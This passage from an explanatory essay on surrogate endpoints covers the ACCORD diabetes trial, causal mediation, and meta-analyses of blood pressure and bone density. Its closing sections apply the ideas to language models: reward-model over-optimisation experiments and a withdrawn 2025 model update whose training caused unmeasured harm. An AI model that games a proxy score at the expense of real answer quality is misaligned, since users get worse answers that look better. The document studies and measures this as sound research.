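An obvious possible cause was severe hypoglycaemia, in which a patient's glucose falls so low that he or she needs help from someone else. Low glucose can disturb the heart's rhythm. Bonds, Miller and colleagues (2010), in *The association between symptomatic, severe hypoglycaemia and mortality in type 2 diabetes*, found that 16% of patients in the intensive arm had at least one episode, compared with 5% in the standard arm. In both arms, patients who had an episode died at a higher rate than those who did not.

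The recorded episodes still explain little of the excess. The analysis covered 254 deaths in the intensive arm and 197 in the standard arm. Bonds and colleagues attribute only five of the 57 extra deaths to the additional episodes. Doctors who reviewed the deaths judged that hypoglycaemia had definitely played a part in one and probably in three. Unrecorded episodes, such as those during sleep, could have killed more people. A more recent review, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, still links the harm to hypoglycaemia.

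*Epidemiologic Relationships Between A1C and All-Cause Mortality* (2010) associates the excess risk with HbA1c that stayed above 7% despite intensive treatment. This is evidence against another suggestion, that a very low HbA1c is itself dangerous. Doctors may have given the patients whose HbA1c stayed high more and more drugs to reach the target, or those patients may have been sicker from the start.

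The drugs could also be responsible. Wilson notes in *ACCORD* that almost half of the patients in the intensive arm took three or more oral drugs, with or without insulin, and that more patients gained over 10 kg in this arm than in the standard arm. In ADVANCE, doctors based intensive treatment on one drug, gliclazide, and patients in the intensive arm weighed only 0.7 kg more on average than those in the standard arm. In UKPDS, patients on metformin, another glucose-lowering drug, had a 36% lower risk of death than patients on conventional treatment, according to *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications*. HbA1c may therefore be a better surrogate for some drugs than for others. But the trials also differed in their patients and in how fast glucose fell, so comparing them cannot isolate the drugs' effects.

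Finally, the excess could be partly due to chance. The lower limit of the confidence interval was only just above 1, and trials that stop early because of a striking difference tend to overestimate that difference. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality*, a re-analysis of ACCORD that adjusts for patients who switched treatment, finds that intensive treatment prevented deaths. The randomised comparison deserves more weight because it doesn't need the modelling assumptions behind that result. It shows that the strategy as a whole probably caused deaths, but not which part of the strategy was responsible.

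### Where a surrogate lies on the causal pathway

Fleming and DeMets had explained in their 1996 paper how such failures arise. In the simplest case, S is not on the causal path to T, like the protein that drug B cleared from the blood in the invented example. Similarly, a blood transfusion can lower HbA1c in someone with diabetes by adding haemoglobin from donors without diabetes, even though it doesn't lower glucose.

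A surrogate may also lie on only one of several causal paths to the outcome. People with diabetes die of heart disease partly because of high blood pressure and cholesterol. A drug that lowers only glucose leaves those causes in place, so its benefit will be smaller than the correlation between HbA1c and death suggests. A drug that works along a different path will look useless when judged by the surrogate. ADVANCE also tested blood pressure drugs, which reduced deaths, but a researcher who judged them by HbA1c would have had no reason to recommend them.

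The most dangerous case is a drug that affects T by a path that bypasses S. Suppose that in ACCORD the fall in HbA1c prevented 5 deaths per 1,000 patients. Since about 40 per 1,000 died in the standard arm and 50 in the intensive arm, the treatment must have caused 15 deaths by other paths:

change in deaths = −5 (through HbA1c) + 15 (by other paths) = +10

Other combinations give the same total. Lower HbA1c might have had no effect, with other paths causing all 10 deaths, or lower glucose might itself have caused all 10. The death counts alone fit all of these equally well.

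Whether the harm grows with the dose also matters. Suppose each percentage-point reduction in HbA1c prevents 5 deaths per 1,000 patients. If the drug causes 3 deaths per 1,000 at any dose, a half-point reduction results in a net 0.5 extra deaths, while a two-point reduction prevents a net 7, so a large enough effect on S is good evidence of benefit. But if the drug causes 6 deaths per 1,000 for each point of reduction, every further reduction makes the result worse. Buyse and colleagues make the same distinction for cancer drugs, where a lethal side effect may or may not increase with the benefit.

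### Direct and indirect effects

To separate the paths, statisticians imagine outcomes that no one can observe. Let S(1) be the HbA1c a patient would have on intensive treatment and S(0) the HbA1c the same patient would have on standard treatment. Let T(z, s) be the outcome under treatment z if HbA1c were somehow set to s. Averaged over patients, the effects are:

total effect = T(1, S(1)) − T(0, S(0))

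indirect effect = T(1, S(1)) − T(1, S(0))

direct effect = T(1, S(0)) − T(0, S(0))

The indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect. In the first example above, T(1, S(1)) is 50 deaths per 1,000 and T(0, S(0)) is 40. The remaining term, T(1, S(0)), is 55. It is the death rate if patients took all the intensive drugs but kept the HbA1c they would have had on standard treatment. The indirect effect is 50 − 55 = −5 and the direct effect is 55 − 40 = +15.

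No patient has ever been in the situation that T(1, S(0)) describes, so researchers have to estimate that outcome, usually by comparing patients in different arms who have the same HbA1c. Unmeasured common causes of S and T can distort this comparison, as they can distort a test of Prentice's fourth condition. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl for the underlying point that selecting patients with a given S is not equivalent to setting S in an experiment.

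Some researchers prefer to ask what the treatment would do if S, here HbA1c, took the same value in everyone, say 7%. An experiment could in principle measure this "controlled" direct effect, but doctors can bring HbA1c to 7% with diet, metformin or insulin, and the risk of death may depend on which they choose.

### Principal stratification

Comparing treatments only among patients who had a particular event after treatment began can be misleading. Among ACCORD patients who had an episode of severe hypoglycaemia, 6.5% of those in the intensive arm died, compared with 8.2% in the standard arm. Someone whose glucose falls dangerously low even on the more lenient standard treatment is probably frail, while intensive treatment can cause episodes in healthier people too. The lower death rate therefore doesn't show that intensive treatment protects people who have such episodes.

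Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution in 2002. They group patients into principal strata according to what would happen to them under each treatment. Because a patient's stratum does not depend on which treatment the patient receives, comparing the two arms within a stratum is as fair as comparing the two arms as randomised.

Bonds and colleagues' counts illustrate this. In the intensive arm, 816 of 5,106 patients had an episode, compared with 256 of 5,088 in the standard arm. If intensive treatment never prevents an episode, about 5% of patients would have one under either treatment, 11% only under intensive treatment, and 84% under neither. The patients with episodes in the intensive arm come from the first two strata, but those in the standard arm come only from the first, so the two groups are not comparable.

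The 84% of patients who would have had no recorded hypoglycaemia on either treatment matter most for explaining the deaths. If intensive treatment killed people only through recorded hypoglycaemia, this group's death rate would be the same in both arms. In the intensive arm, the group is everyone without an episode, and 201 of these 4,290 patients died (4.7%). In the standard arm, 176 patients without an episode died, but the patients without an episode also include the 11% who would have had one on intensive treatment. The group should contain about 4,275 of the standard patients, so its death rate there would be at most 4.1%, even if it included all 176 deaths. This suggests that some of the harm did not occur through recorded hypoglycaemia, although chance could produce a gap of 0.6 points.

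Frangakis and Rubin applied the same idea to surrogates. As Weir and Taylor explain, they required "causal necessity", meaning that the treatment can affect T only in patients whose S it affects. S is a principal surrogate if, among patients who would have the same S under either treatment, T is also the same on average under both. In ACCORD, patients whose HbA1c would not respond to intensive treatment would have to be equally likely to die in either arm. The condition does not restrict the treatment's effect on patients whose HbA1c would respond, who are the ones doctors hope to help.

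### The surrogate paradox

*Criteria for surrogate end points* shows that the surrogate paradox can occur even when S meets the definition of a principal surrogate. In this paradox, a drug improves S and a better S leads to a better T, yet the drug worsens T. ACCORD is probably an example, because lower HbA1c was associated with lower mortality among its patients, but the strategy that lowered HbA1c raised mortality.

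The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three sources of the paradox in 2013. One is a direct effect, as in the example where 15 deaths by other paths outweigh the 5 that lower HbA1c prevents. Another is confounding, when something else causes both S and T. Healthier patients may reach a low HbA1c more easily and also live longer, so low HbA1c could predict survival even if lowering it did harm.

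Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, give a formula that combines these two sources. Let X be 1 for healthy patients and 0 for the rest, with half of the patients in each group and half of each group treated:

S = Z + αX + random variation

T = −Z + αX + random variation

Higher values are better for both S and T. Treatment raises S by 1 and lowers T by 1 in every patient, whatever the value of α. But the correlation between S and T is (α² − 1)/(α² + 5), which is 0.94 when α is 10 and approaches 1 as α grows.

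The third source is that the drug improves S in some people while S matters for T mainly in others. In an invented example, the risk of death depends only on the HbA1c a patient reaches, so there is no direct effect and no confounding. Intensive treatment lowers HbA1c from 7% to 6% in 700 well-controlled patients, which does not reduce their risk. Of the 300 patients who start at 8%, 100 find the regimen unbearable, stop taking their drugs and end at 9%.

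| HbA1c reached | Risk of death | Standard: patients | Standard: deaths | Intensive: patients | Intensive: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3% | 0 | 0 | 700 | 21 |
| 7% | 3% | 700 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 4% | 300 | 12 | 200 | 8 |
| 9% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8 |
| All | | 1,000 (average 7.3%) | 33 | 1,000 (average 6.7%) | 37 |

The average HbA1c falls by 0.6 points and deaths rise from 33 to 37, even though lower HbA1c never hurts anyone. This surrogate satisfies Prentice's fourth condition, because patients with the same HbA1c face the same risk in both arms. It is also a principal surrogate, because the 200 patients whose HbA1c stays at 8% have the same risk under either treatment. The problem is visible in the distribution of HbA1c. Deaths could rise only because the treatment increased the number of patients above some level of HbA1c.

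A surrogate can also mislead when the treatment helps everyone. Suppose a clinic can treat only half its patients. Treatment would raise T by 3 and S by 3 in one half of them, and T by 1 and S by 5 in the other. If the clinic chooses the patients with the largest expected gain in S, it treats those who benefit least, and their T rises by 1. If it chose at random, T would rise by an average of 2 among those treated. Xu and colleagues therefore propose judging a surrogate by the quality of the treatment decisions it leads to.

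### Assumptions that data cannot check

Researchers can only draw the causal paths they know, and nobody had identified a path in advance that would have predicted the deaths in ACCORD. Fleming and DeMets accept this limitation, so they would use surrogates to screen drugs in early trials but would almost always measure the clinical outcome itself before doctors adopt a drug.

Estimates of direct and indirect effects assume that researchers have measured every important common cause of S and T. Researchers can't be sure they have, so they usually add a sensitivity analysis to calculate how strongly a hidden cause would have to influence both S and T to overturn the result. If a weak influence would be enough, the estimate deserves little trust. This approach is reasonable, but researchers must still judge how strong the hidden causes are likely to be.

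In principal stratification, researchers can't observe which stratum each patient belongs to, because nobody receives both treatments. The hypoglycaemia calculation above had to assume that intensive treatment never prevents an episode, which could be wrong for some patients. Vaccine researchers have a better way to infer the strata. Unvaccinated people usually have no antibodies to a new infection, so S(0) is known, and researchers can vaccinate the placebo group at the end of a trial to estimate what S(1) would have been. There is no similarly convenient method for HbA1c, because it varies in everyone.

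Most conditions that rule out the surrogate paradox refer to quantities that trials never record. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers conditions that involve only observed data, so researchers can test them. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* instead measures how likely the paradox is, which is useful when researchers cannot exclude it.

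### Tracing the paths in AI

AI developers can apply the same reasoning to an automatic score. The score may reward something that merely accompanies good answers, such as length, or it may cover only accuracy when users also care about tone. Training may also cause harm that the score doesn't measure, as with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

Because developers can give the old and new versions of a model the same prompt, they can observe S(0) and S(1) together. This lets them identify the principal strata, at least if they average out random variation over several answers to each prompt. They can then pick out the prompts on which the score did not change and ask people to compare the two versions' answers blind. If people consistently prefer the old answers, training has made the model worse in a way the score does not reflect.

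Developers can also change one feature of an answer directly. If the new version writes longer answers, an editor can shorten them to the old length without removing substance, and raters can judge them again. A doctor cannot restore a patient's old HbA1c while leaving everything else about the treatment in place.

These checks work best when T is a rating of a single answer. If T is whether people learn more or make better decisions after months of use, each person can use only one version from the start, so the developer, like a doctor, sees only one outcome per person.

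## Blood pressure and bone density, and validation across many trials

In the meta-analytic approach, researchers check whether, across completed trials, treatments with larger effects on the surrogate (S) also had larger effects on the true outcome (T). They can do this without knowing the causal paths that they missed in ACCORD. Larger reductions in blood pressure generally came with larger reductions in stroke, and larger gains in bone density with larger reductions in fractures. For bone density, researchers needed 12 years to collect the trials and persuade the FDA.

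### Treating each trial as one data point

The statisticians Michael Daniels and Michael Hughes developed an early version of the method in 1997 for HIV trials, in which the count of CD4 immune cells stood in for AIDS or death. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed a version with two stages. First, they estimate two treatment effects in each trial i:

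S = μ_Si + α_i Z + ε_S

T = μ_Ti + β_i Z + ε_T

Z is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the others, so α_i is the drug's effect on S in trial i and β_i is its effect on T. The μ terms are the averages in the control arm, and the ε terms are each patient's differences from the average of their arm. The second stage treats the pairs of effects (α_i, β_i) as draws from a larger population of possible trials, and estimates how much each effect varies and how closely the two vary together.

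Each stage gives a measure of surrogacy. In their simplest form, the two measures are:

R²_trial = covariance(α, β)² / [variance(α) × variance(β)]

R²_indiv = covariance(ε_S, ε_T)² / [variance(ε_S) × variance(ε_T)]

R²_trial is the share of the variation in effects on T that the effects on S account for. R²_indiv measures how well a patient's S predicts the same patient's T, after allowing for the trial and the treatment. Both range from 0 to 1.

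The variances in R²_trial are those of the true effects, which differ from the estimates because every trial has sampling error. Random error in the estimates usually makes the relation look weaker than it is. But S and T are measured in the same patients, so their errors can also be correlated. If healthier patients are assigned to the drug arm by chance, both S and T will look better there. Enough of these chance imbalances would produce a correlation between the estimated effects even if the true effects were unrelated. Modelling S and T jointly lets statisticians estimate this shared error and remove it.

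Trials also differ in their patients, designs and doses. Buyse and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a relation that stays the same despite these differences is more likely to hold in the next trial.

### A worked example

Suppose six trials have compared blood pressure drugs with placebo. All the numbers here are invented.

| Trial | Fall in systolic pressure compared with placebo | Reduction in strokes |
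|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mmHg | 1% |
| 2 | 4 mmHg | 19% |
| 3 | 6 mmHg | 22% |
| 4 | 8 mmHg | 20% |
| 5 | 10 mmHg | 23% |
| 6 | 12 mmHg | 41% |

The best-fitting line predicts a 3% reduction in strokes for each mmHg fall in pressure. The variance of the falls in pressure is 14, the variance of the stroke reductions is 162, and their covariance is 42. R² is therefore 42² / (14 × 162), or 0.78. With only six trials, this estimate is very uncertain, and an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.97.

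Suppose each stroke estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, while the falls in pressure are estimated almost exactly. Sampling error then accounts for 5², or 25, of the variance of 162, and true differences between the drugs account for the remaining 137. R²_trial rises to 42² / (14 × 137), or 0.92.

A regulator with a new drug needs to know whether its effect on S is large enough to predict an effect on T. The surrogate threshold effect, which Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed in 2006, is the smallest effect on S for which the prediction interval for the effect on T excludes zero. In the example, a drug that lowers pressure by 5 mmHg has a predicted stroke reduction of 15%, but the 95% prediction interval runs from a 6% increase to a 36% reduction. A drug that lowers pressure by 9 mmHg has a predicted reduction of 27%, with an interval from 6% to 48%. The lower limit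 crosses zero at 6.7 mmHg, which is the threshold.

Part of that threshold reflects a shortage of data. Molenberghs distinguishes the threshold for a limited set of trials from the threshold if both the past trials and the new trial were infinitely large. The only uncertainty left would then be the true scatter around the line, which has a variance of (1 − R²_trial) × variance(β). In the example this variance is about 11, and the threshold falls to 2.2 mmHg. More trials could therefore make the same surrogate much more useful.

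### Blood pressure and stroke

Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, carried out this analysis on real trials. They found 18 that compared blood pressure drugs with placebo or no treatment for at least six months and recorded enough strokes. The drugs included diuretics, beta blockers and three other classes. In one trial, a fall of 22.5 mmHg in systolic pressure accompanied a 45% reduction in strokes, and in another, a fall of 5 mmHg accompanied a reduction of only 4%. The relation was far from exact, since a third trial achieved a 45% reduction with a fall of 10.3 mmHg. The results before any correction for errors in measuring blood pressure were:

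| True outcome | R², systolic | Threshold, systolic | R², diastolic | Threshold, diastolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0.37 | 7.4 mmHg | 0.58 | 2.6 mmHg |
| Cardiovascular death | 0.15 | None | 0.05 | None |
| Death from any cause | 0.06 | None | 0.02 | None |

These R² values for stroke are modest, given that many researchers regard blood pressure as the closest thing to a gold standard among surrogates. Blood pressure was a much worse surrogate for death. No fall in pressure within the range of these trials was large enough to predict fewer deaths with 95% confidence. Blood pressure drugs did prevent deaths in some trials, such as ADVANCE, but a regulator could not have inferred this from blood pressure alone using these data.

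Lassere and colleagues prefer to assume that 10% of the variance in the measured effects on blood pressure is noise. Correcting for this raises R² for stroke to 0.41 for systolic and 0.64 for diastolic pressure, and lowers the thresholds to 7.1 and 2.4 mmHg. If 40% of the variance were noise, R² would be 0.61 and 0.96. Such a large correction seems hard to justify, because random errors in individual readings mostly cancel out when researchers average them over thousands of patients. The systolic threshold changes less than R² does, falling only to 5.9 mmHg under the largest correction, which is one reason to report the threshold.

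A drug that misses the threshold may still work, because the threshold is the point at which a researcher can predict a benefit without counting strokes. In a trial of the diuretic indapamide, systolic pressure fell by only 5.9 mmHg, but 159 patients on the drug had strokes, compared with 217 in a placebo group of almost the same size.

The thresholds also apply only to comparisons with placebo or no treatment, and Lassere and colleagues expect larger ones when both arms receive a drug. In one such comparison, the investigators of ALLHAT, a large North American trial, stopped treating patients with doxazosin in 2000 because they were developing heart failure at about twice the rate of patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic. Systolic pressure was only 2 to 3 mmHg higher on doxazosin. Lassere and colleagues estimate about 2% fewer strokes for each mmHg reduction, so that gap would lead to roughly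 4% to 7% more strokes. The investigators found 19% more, but the confidence interval began at 1%, so the difference in pressure might explain the extra strokes. It seems much less likely to explain the doubling of heart failure. Doctors who chose between the two drugs on blood pressure alone would have thought them nearly equivalent.

### Bone density and the SABRE project

Osteoporosis weakens bones, and drugs for it are meant to prevent fractures. Fractures are infrequent, so a late-stage trial that counts them typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 participants and costs more than $500 million, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). A trial that instead measured bone mineral density might need 500 to 1,000 participants and cost less than $100 million.

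Regulators had good reason to distrust bone density. Fluoride increases it, but in a pivotal trial patients on fluoride did not have fewer fractures. Later research found that fluoride changes the chemistry of bone mineral, making bone denser but more brittle. Most other osteoporosis drugs instead slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate its growth.

In 2013 a group of academics began the Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) to test whether density was a valid surrogate for these kinds of drugs. The project needed no new trials, because the patients had already taken the drugs and had their scans. But about 15 companies had run the main trials, and some of the data had changed hands in mergers and licensing deals. ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025) reports a final total of 52 randomised trials with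 160,000 patients. IFP reports that the researchers fitted the project around their other work and raised only about $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of one large fracture trial. They had assembled and analysed the data by 2018, and the regulatory process took another seven years.

*Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) reports an R² of 0.73 (confidence interval 0.33 to 0.84) for vertebral fractures and 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) for all fractures that came to a doctor's attention. The intervals are wide because only 14 and 15 placebo-controlled trials, respectively, had the necessary data. For hip fractures, which are especially dangerous, the project's R² was only 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65).

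How much a drug must increase bone density therefore depends on the type of fracture it is meant to prevent. Eastell, Vittinghoff and colleagues (2022) calculated thresholds from 16 trials with 61,415 participants in *Validation of the Surrogate Threshold Effect for Change in Bone Mineral Density*. The figures below are differences between drug and placebo in the percentage change in hip density after 24 months.

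| Type of fracture | Gain that predicts any reduction | Gain that predicts a reduction of more than 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Hip | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Nonvertebral | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| All fractures | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Eastell and colleagues then checked the thresholds against trials they had not used to calculate them. Fractures fell significantly in 10 of the 11 comparisons where the gain in density exceeded the threshold. The exception was sodium fluoride, which raised density by 4.5% but more than tripled the risk of nonvertebral fractures.

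This check is weaker than it appears. Eastell and colleagues included a comparison only if it had enough fractures for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect, and they calculated power from the effect the trial itself had reported. A trial that meets this standard will nearly always have found a statistically significant effect. A drug that substantially raised density but left fractures unchanged would therefore have been excluded as underpowered. The check could detect a drug that increased fractures, as it did with fluoride, but it would usually miss one that had no effect on them. A fairer test would calculate power from the fracture reduction predicted by the gain in density.

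Most of the trials tested drugs that slow bone breakdown, but Vilaca and colleagues also investigated whether the relation holds for drugs with other mechanisms. When they used density at 24 months, the results for two such drugs, teriparatide and odanacatib, fell on the same line. At 12 months they could include five trials of such drugs, and the results were again compatible with the line, but R² for all drugs was lower (0.59 for vertebral fractures and 0.46 for all clinical fractures). This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were too few trials of these drugs to analyse separately.

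FDA (2025) qualified total hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint on December 19, 2025. Drug developers may use its percentage change after 24 months, measured by a standard X-ray scan, in late-stage trials of treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. It was the first surrogate endpoint to qualify for such trials under a programme Congress established in 2016. The announcement does not specify a minimum gain, although the project's proposal in FDA's *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update* had suggested one, with 3% as an example. Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change As Surrogate* that a fixed minimum would ignore the size of the trial. An average gain of 3% is much less certain in 50 patients than in 1,000.

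Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, stresses that the evidence compares groups, so it doesn't show that a woman whose density rises on a drug will avoid a fracture. The evidence also doesn't cover safety. The drug odanacatib raised hip density by 4.6% and roughly halved both vertebral and hip fractures, as its effect on density would suggest. But its manufacturer, Merck, abandoned it after an analysis found an increased risk of stroke. Merck had enrolled more than 16,000 women, whereas a trial with 1,000 participants would have shown the gain in density but probably not the strokes. Smaller, cheaper trials of efficacy may therefore leave regulators knowing less about harm.

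### Surrogates for survival in cancer

Cancer researchers often use progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, as a surrogate for overall survival. Molenberghs gives an R²_trial of 0.94 for advanced ovarian cancer, but 0.57 for one set of colorectal cancer trials. Estimates from other colorectal datasets range from 0.75 to 0.88, some with very wide intervals. In breast cancer, tumour response was much more weakly related to later outcomes, with an R² of about 0.03.

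Even the ovarian figure is less impressive than it looks. Buyse and colleagues had only four trials, too few for the method, so they divided the two largest by treatment centre and analysed 50 units. Every unit compared the same two drug combinations, which differed only in whether they included adriamycin. The high R² means that adriamycin's effect on progression predicted its effect on survival across these units. A doctor would need trials of other drugs to know whether the relation holds for them. Lassere and colleagues add that progression-free survival counts deaths as well as progression, so some correlation with overall survival is inevitable.

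Bujkiewicz, Ciani and colleagues note in *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* that delaying progression may also fail to lengthen life when patients have other effective treatments afterwards. A relation between progression and survival that held when doctors had little to offer after a first drug failed may therefore weaken as later treatments improve.

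### Applying past trials to a new treatment

Every prediction from a meta-analysis assumes that the new trial's effects on the surrogate and on the clinical outcome come from the same population as those in the earlier trials. Fluoride's effects clearly did not, and no one could have learned this from the earlier trials, because none of their drugs made bone brittle. A high R² and a narrow prediction interval describe only how drugs have behaved so far, so someone has to argue separately that the next drug is similar.

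Baker (2017), in *Five criteria for using a surrogate endpoint to predict treatment effect*, therefore combines statistical and clinical requirements:

1. A trial using the surrogate must not need too many more patients than a trial using the true outcome to estimate the treatment effect equally precisely.
2. Predictions from the surrogate must separate more effective treatments from less effective ones well enough.
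3. The new treatment must work by a biological mechanism similar to those of the earlier treatments.
4. Patients must receive similar further treatment after researchers measure the surrogate.
5. The risk of harmful side effects appearing after that point must be negligible.

A developer can calculate the first two criteria from past trials, but the others require judgement about the new treatment. Fluoride fails the criterion on mechanism, the cancer drugs whose benefit disappears because of later treatments fail the one on further treatment, and a drug like odanacatib could fail the one on side effects. The side-effect criterion is very demanding because researchers usually learn about late harms only by following many patients for years. Baker's criteria are strict enough that many surrogates will be suitable for screening treatments but not for making a final recommendation.

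Bujkiewicz and colleagues wrote a 2026 report for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research. Its readers include the agencies that decide which drugs a health system will pay for. The report recommends a systematic search for relevant trials, records for individual patients where possible, and estimates of both the trial-level and the individual-level association. The analysis should allow for error in the effects on both S and T, and for the correlation between those errors. Ordinary regression does not do this, even when larger trials get more weight. The blood pressure and bone density analyses above used weighted regression without modelling the correlation. The resulting bias is probably small, because trials with thousands of patients measure average blood pressure and bone density quite precisely.

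The report also recommends testing a surrogate's predictions by cross-validation, in which researchers leave out one trial, fit the model to the rest and predict the omitted trial's result. This is more useful than a minimum R² because a regulator needs a prediction and a realistic estimate of its uncertainty. Among agencies, only Germany's specifies a minimum correlation, while technical guidance for Britain's NICE says such cut-offs may be unnecessary.

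When there are too few trials of similar drugs, Bujkiewicz and colleagues suggest hierarchical models, which borrow information from other classes of drug but allow the relation between S and T to differ between classes. Their example is nivolumab, a cancer drug whose assessment relied on a relation from trials of interferon, which works differently. Experts could estimate how far nivolumab might depart from that relation, and analysts could add this uncertainty to the prediction. This borrowing needs at least three classes and a fairly large number of trials, so Bujkiewicz and colleagues argue that there is an ethical duty to make patient-level data from all randomised trials available. Access to data is less of a problem for a software company that holds the records of all its own A/B tests.

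### The risk of a surrogate paradox in the next trial

A researcher can estimate the chance that a new treatment will improve S but worsen T, instead of asking whether the surrogate is valid in general. In the invented example, the model predicted that the drug that lowers pressure by 5 mmHg would reduce strokes by 15%. The same model puts the chance of seeing more strokes on the drug than on placebo in a new trial of similar size at about 6%. For a drug exactly at the threshold of 6.7 mmHg, the chance is 2.5%.

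Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate this probability without assuming a linear relationship between S and T. From completed trials, they estimate the average curve relating S to T in each arm and how much the curves in individual trials differ from it. They then take the values of S from the new trial and generate, say, 500 pairs of plausible curves, one for each arm. Each pair implies a treatment effect on T, and the share of these effects below zero is the estimated risk of harm. They call this share the "resilience probability", which is confusing because a lower value means a more resilient surrogate.

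Hsiao and Parast consider it unrealistic to assume that the relation between S and T stays exactly the same from trial to trial, so their method lets it vary. But the method still uses past trials to estimate how much the relation can vary. If those trials tested only drugs that slow bone breakdown, the simulated curves would vary about as much as the curves for those drugs did, and the estimated risk for fluoride would be much too low.

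## Training a language model against a reward model

Fluoride increased bone density without preventing fractures, but nobody had deliberately searched for drugs with that flaw. Training against a reward model searches for answers that score highly, so it is likely to find any that score well without being good. The result is over-optimisation, in which the developer raises the score (S) so far that the actual quality of the answers (T) stops improving or gets worse.

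### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its score served as T. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 of these comparisons, and the proxy's score served as S. They optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked both scores.

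They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's answers have moved from the old policy's. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-N it is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in average gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: gain in T = d(α − βd)

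reinforcement learning: gain in T = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes the early benefit of optimisation, and β describes how quickly that benefit wears off. T peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-N, this is at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, T would peak at a gain of 1.25 when N was about 1,400. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1.

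Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so T fell more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

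One of their riddles was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000, about a pothole, had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single question therefore need not follow the smooth curves, which are averages over many questions.

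The gold model is only a stand-in for human raters. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be correlated with each other, so a proxy might track the gold model better than it would human raters. The experiment also leaves out cases in which raters prefer an answer that merely looks right.

### Later measurements of the same curve

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They asked how the peak depends on the amount of preference data, and derived an upper limit:

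gain in T ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of T among answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. Extra data raises the limit slowly, by only 37% from 600 comparisons to 300,000 if p is 1.

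In the experiment, the peak gold score did grow roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, the logarithm itself fitted almost as well (R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for its square root), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form.

Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found over-optimisation there too, using GPT-4's preferences as T. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate it. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert presents this as typical of a training run, in which the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

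### Best-of-N and Prentice's fourth condition

The fourth condition requires that, among answers with the same S, T has the same distribution whether or not the developer has optimised. Best-of-N always meets it for a given prompt. Suppose the system samples N answers independently, picks the one with the highest S and breaks ties at random. An answer's chance of selection depends on its own score and the scores of its rivals, but not on its T. Selection therefore multiplies the frequency of all answers scoring s by the same factor, w(s):

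P(selected answer has S = s and T = t) = w(s) × P(S = s and T = t)

P(selected answer has S = s) = w(s) × P(S = s)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels w(s) and leaves P(T = t | S = s), the distribution before selection.

This is true of any reward model, however bad. Even a random number would pass, although it would fail the third condition, that S predicts T. The proof is still useful because it lets a developer predict the effect of best-of-N without running it. People rate ordinary answers, and the developer estimates the average T at each score, then uses w(s) to calculate the result for any N. When N is large, the result depends on scores that ordinary answers rarely reach, so people must rate enough answers with those scores.

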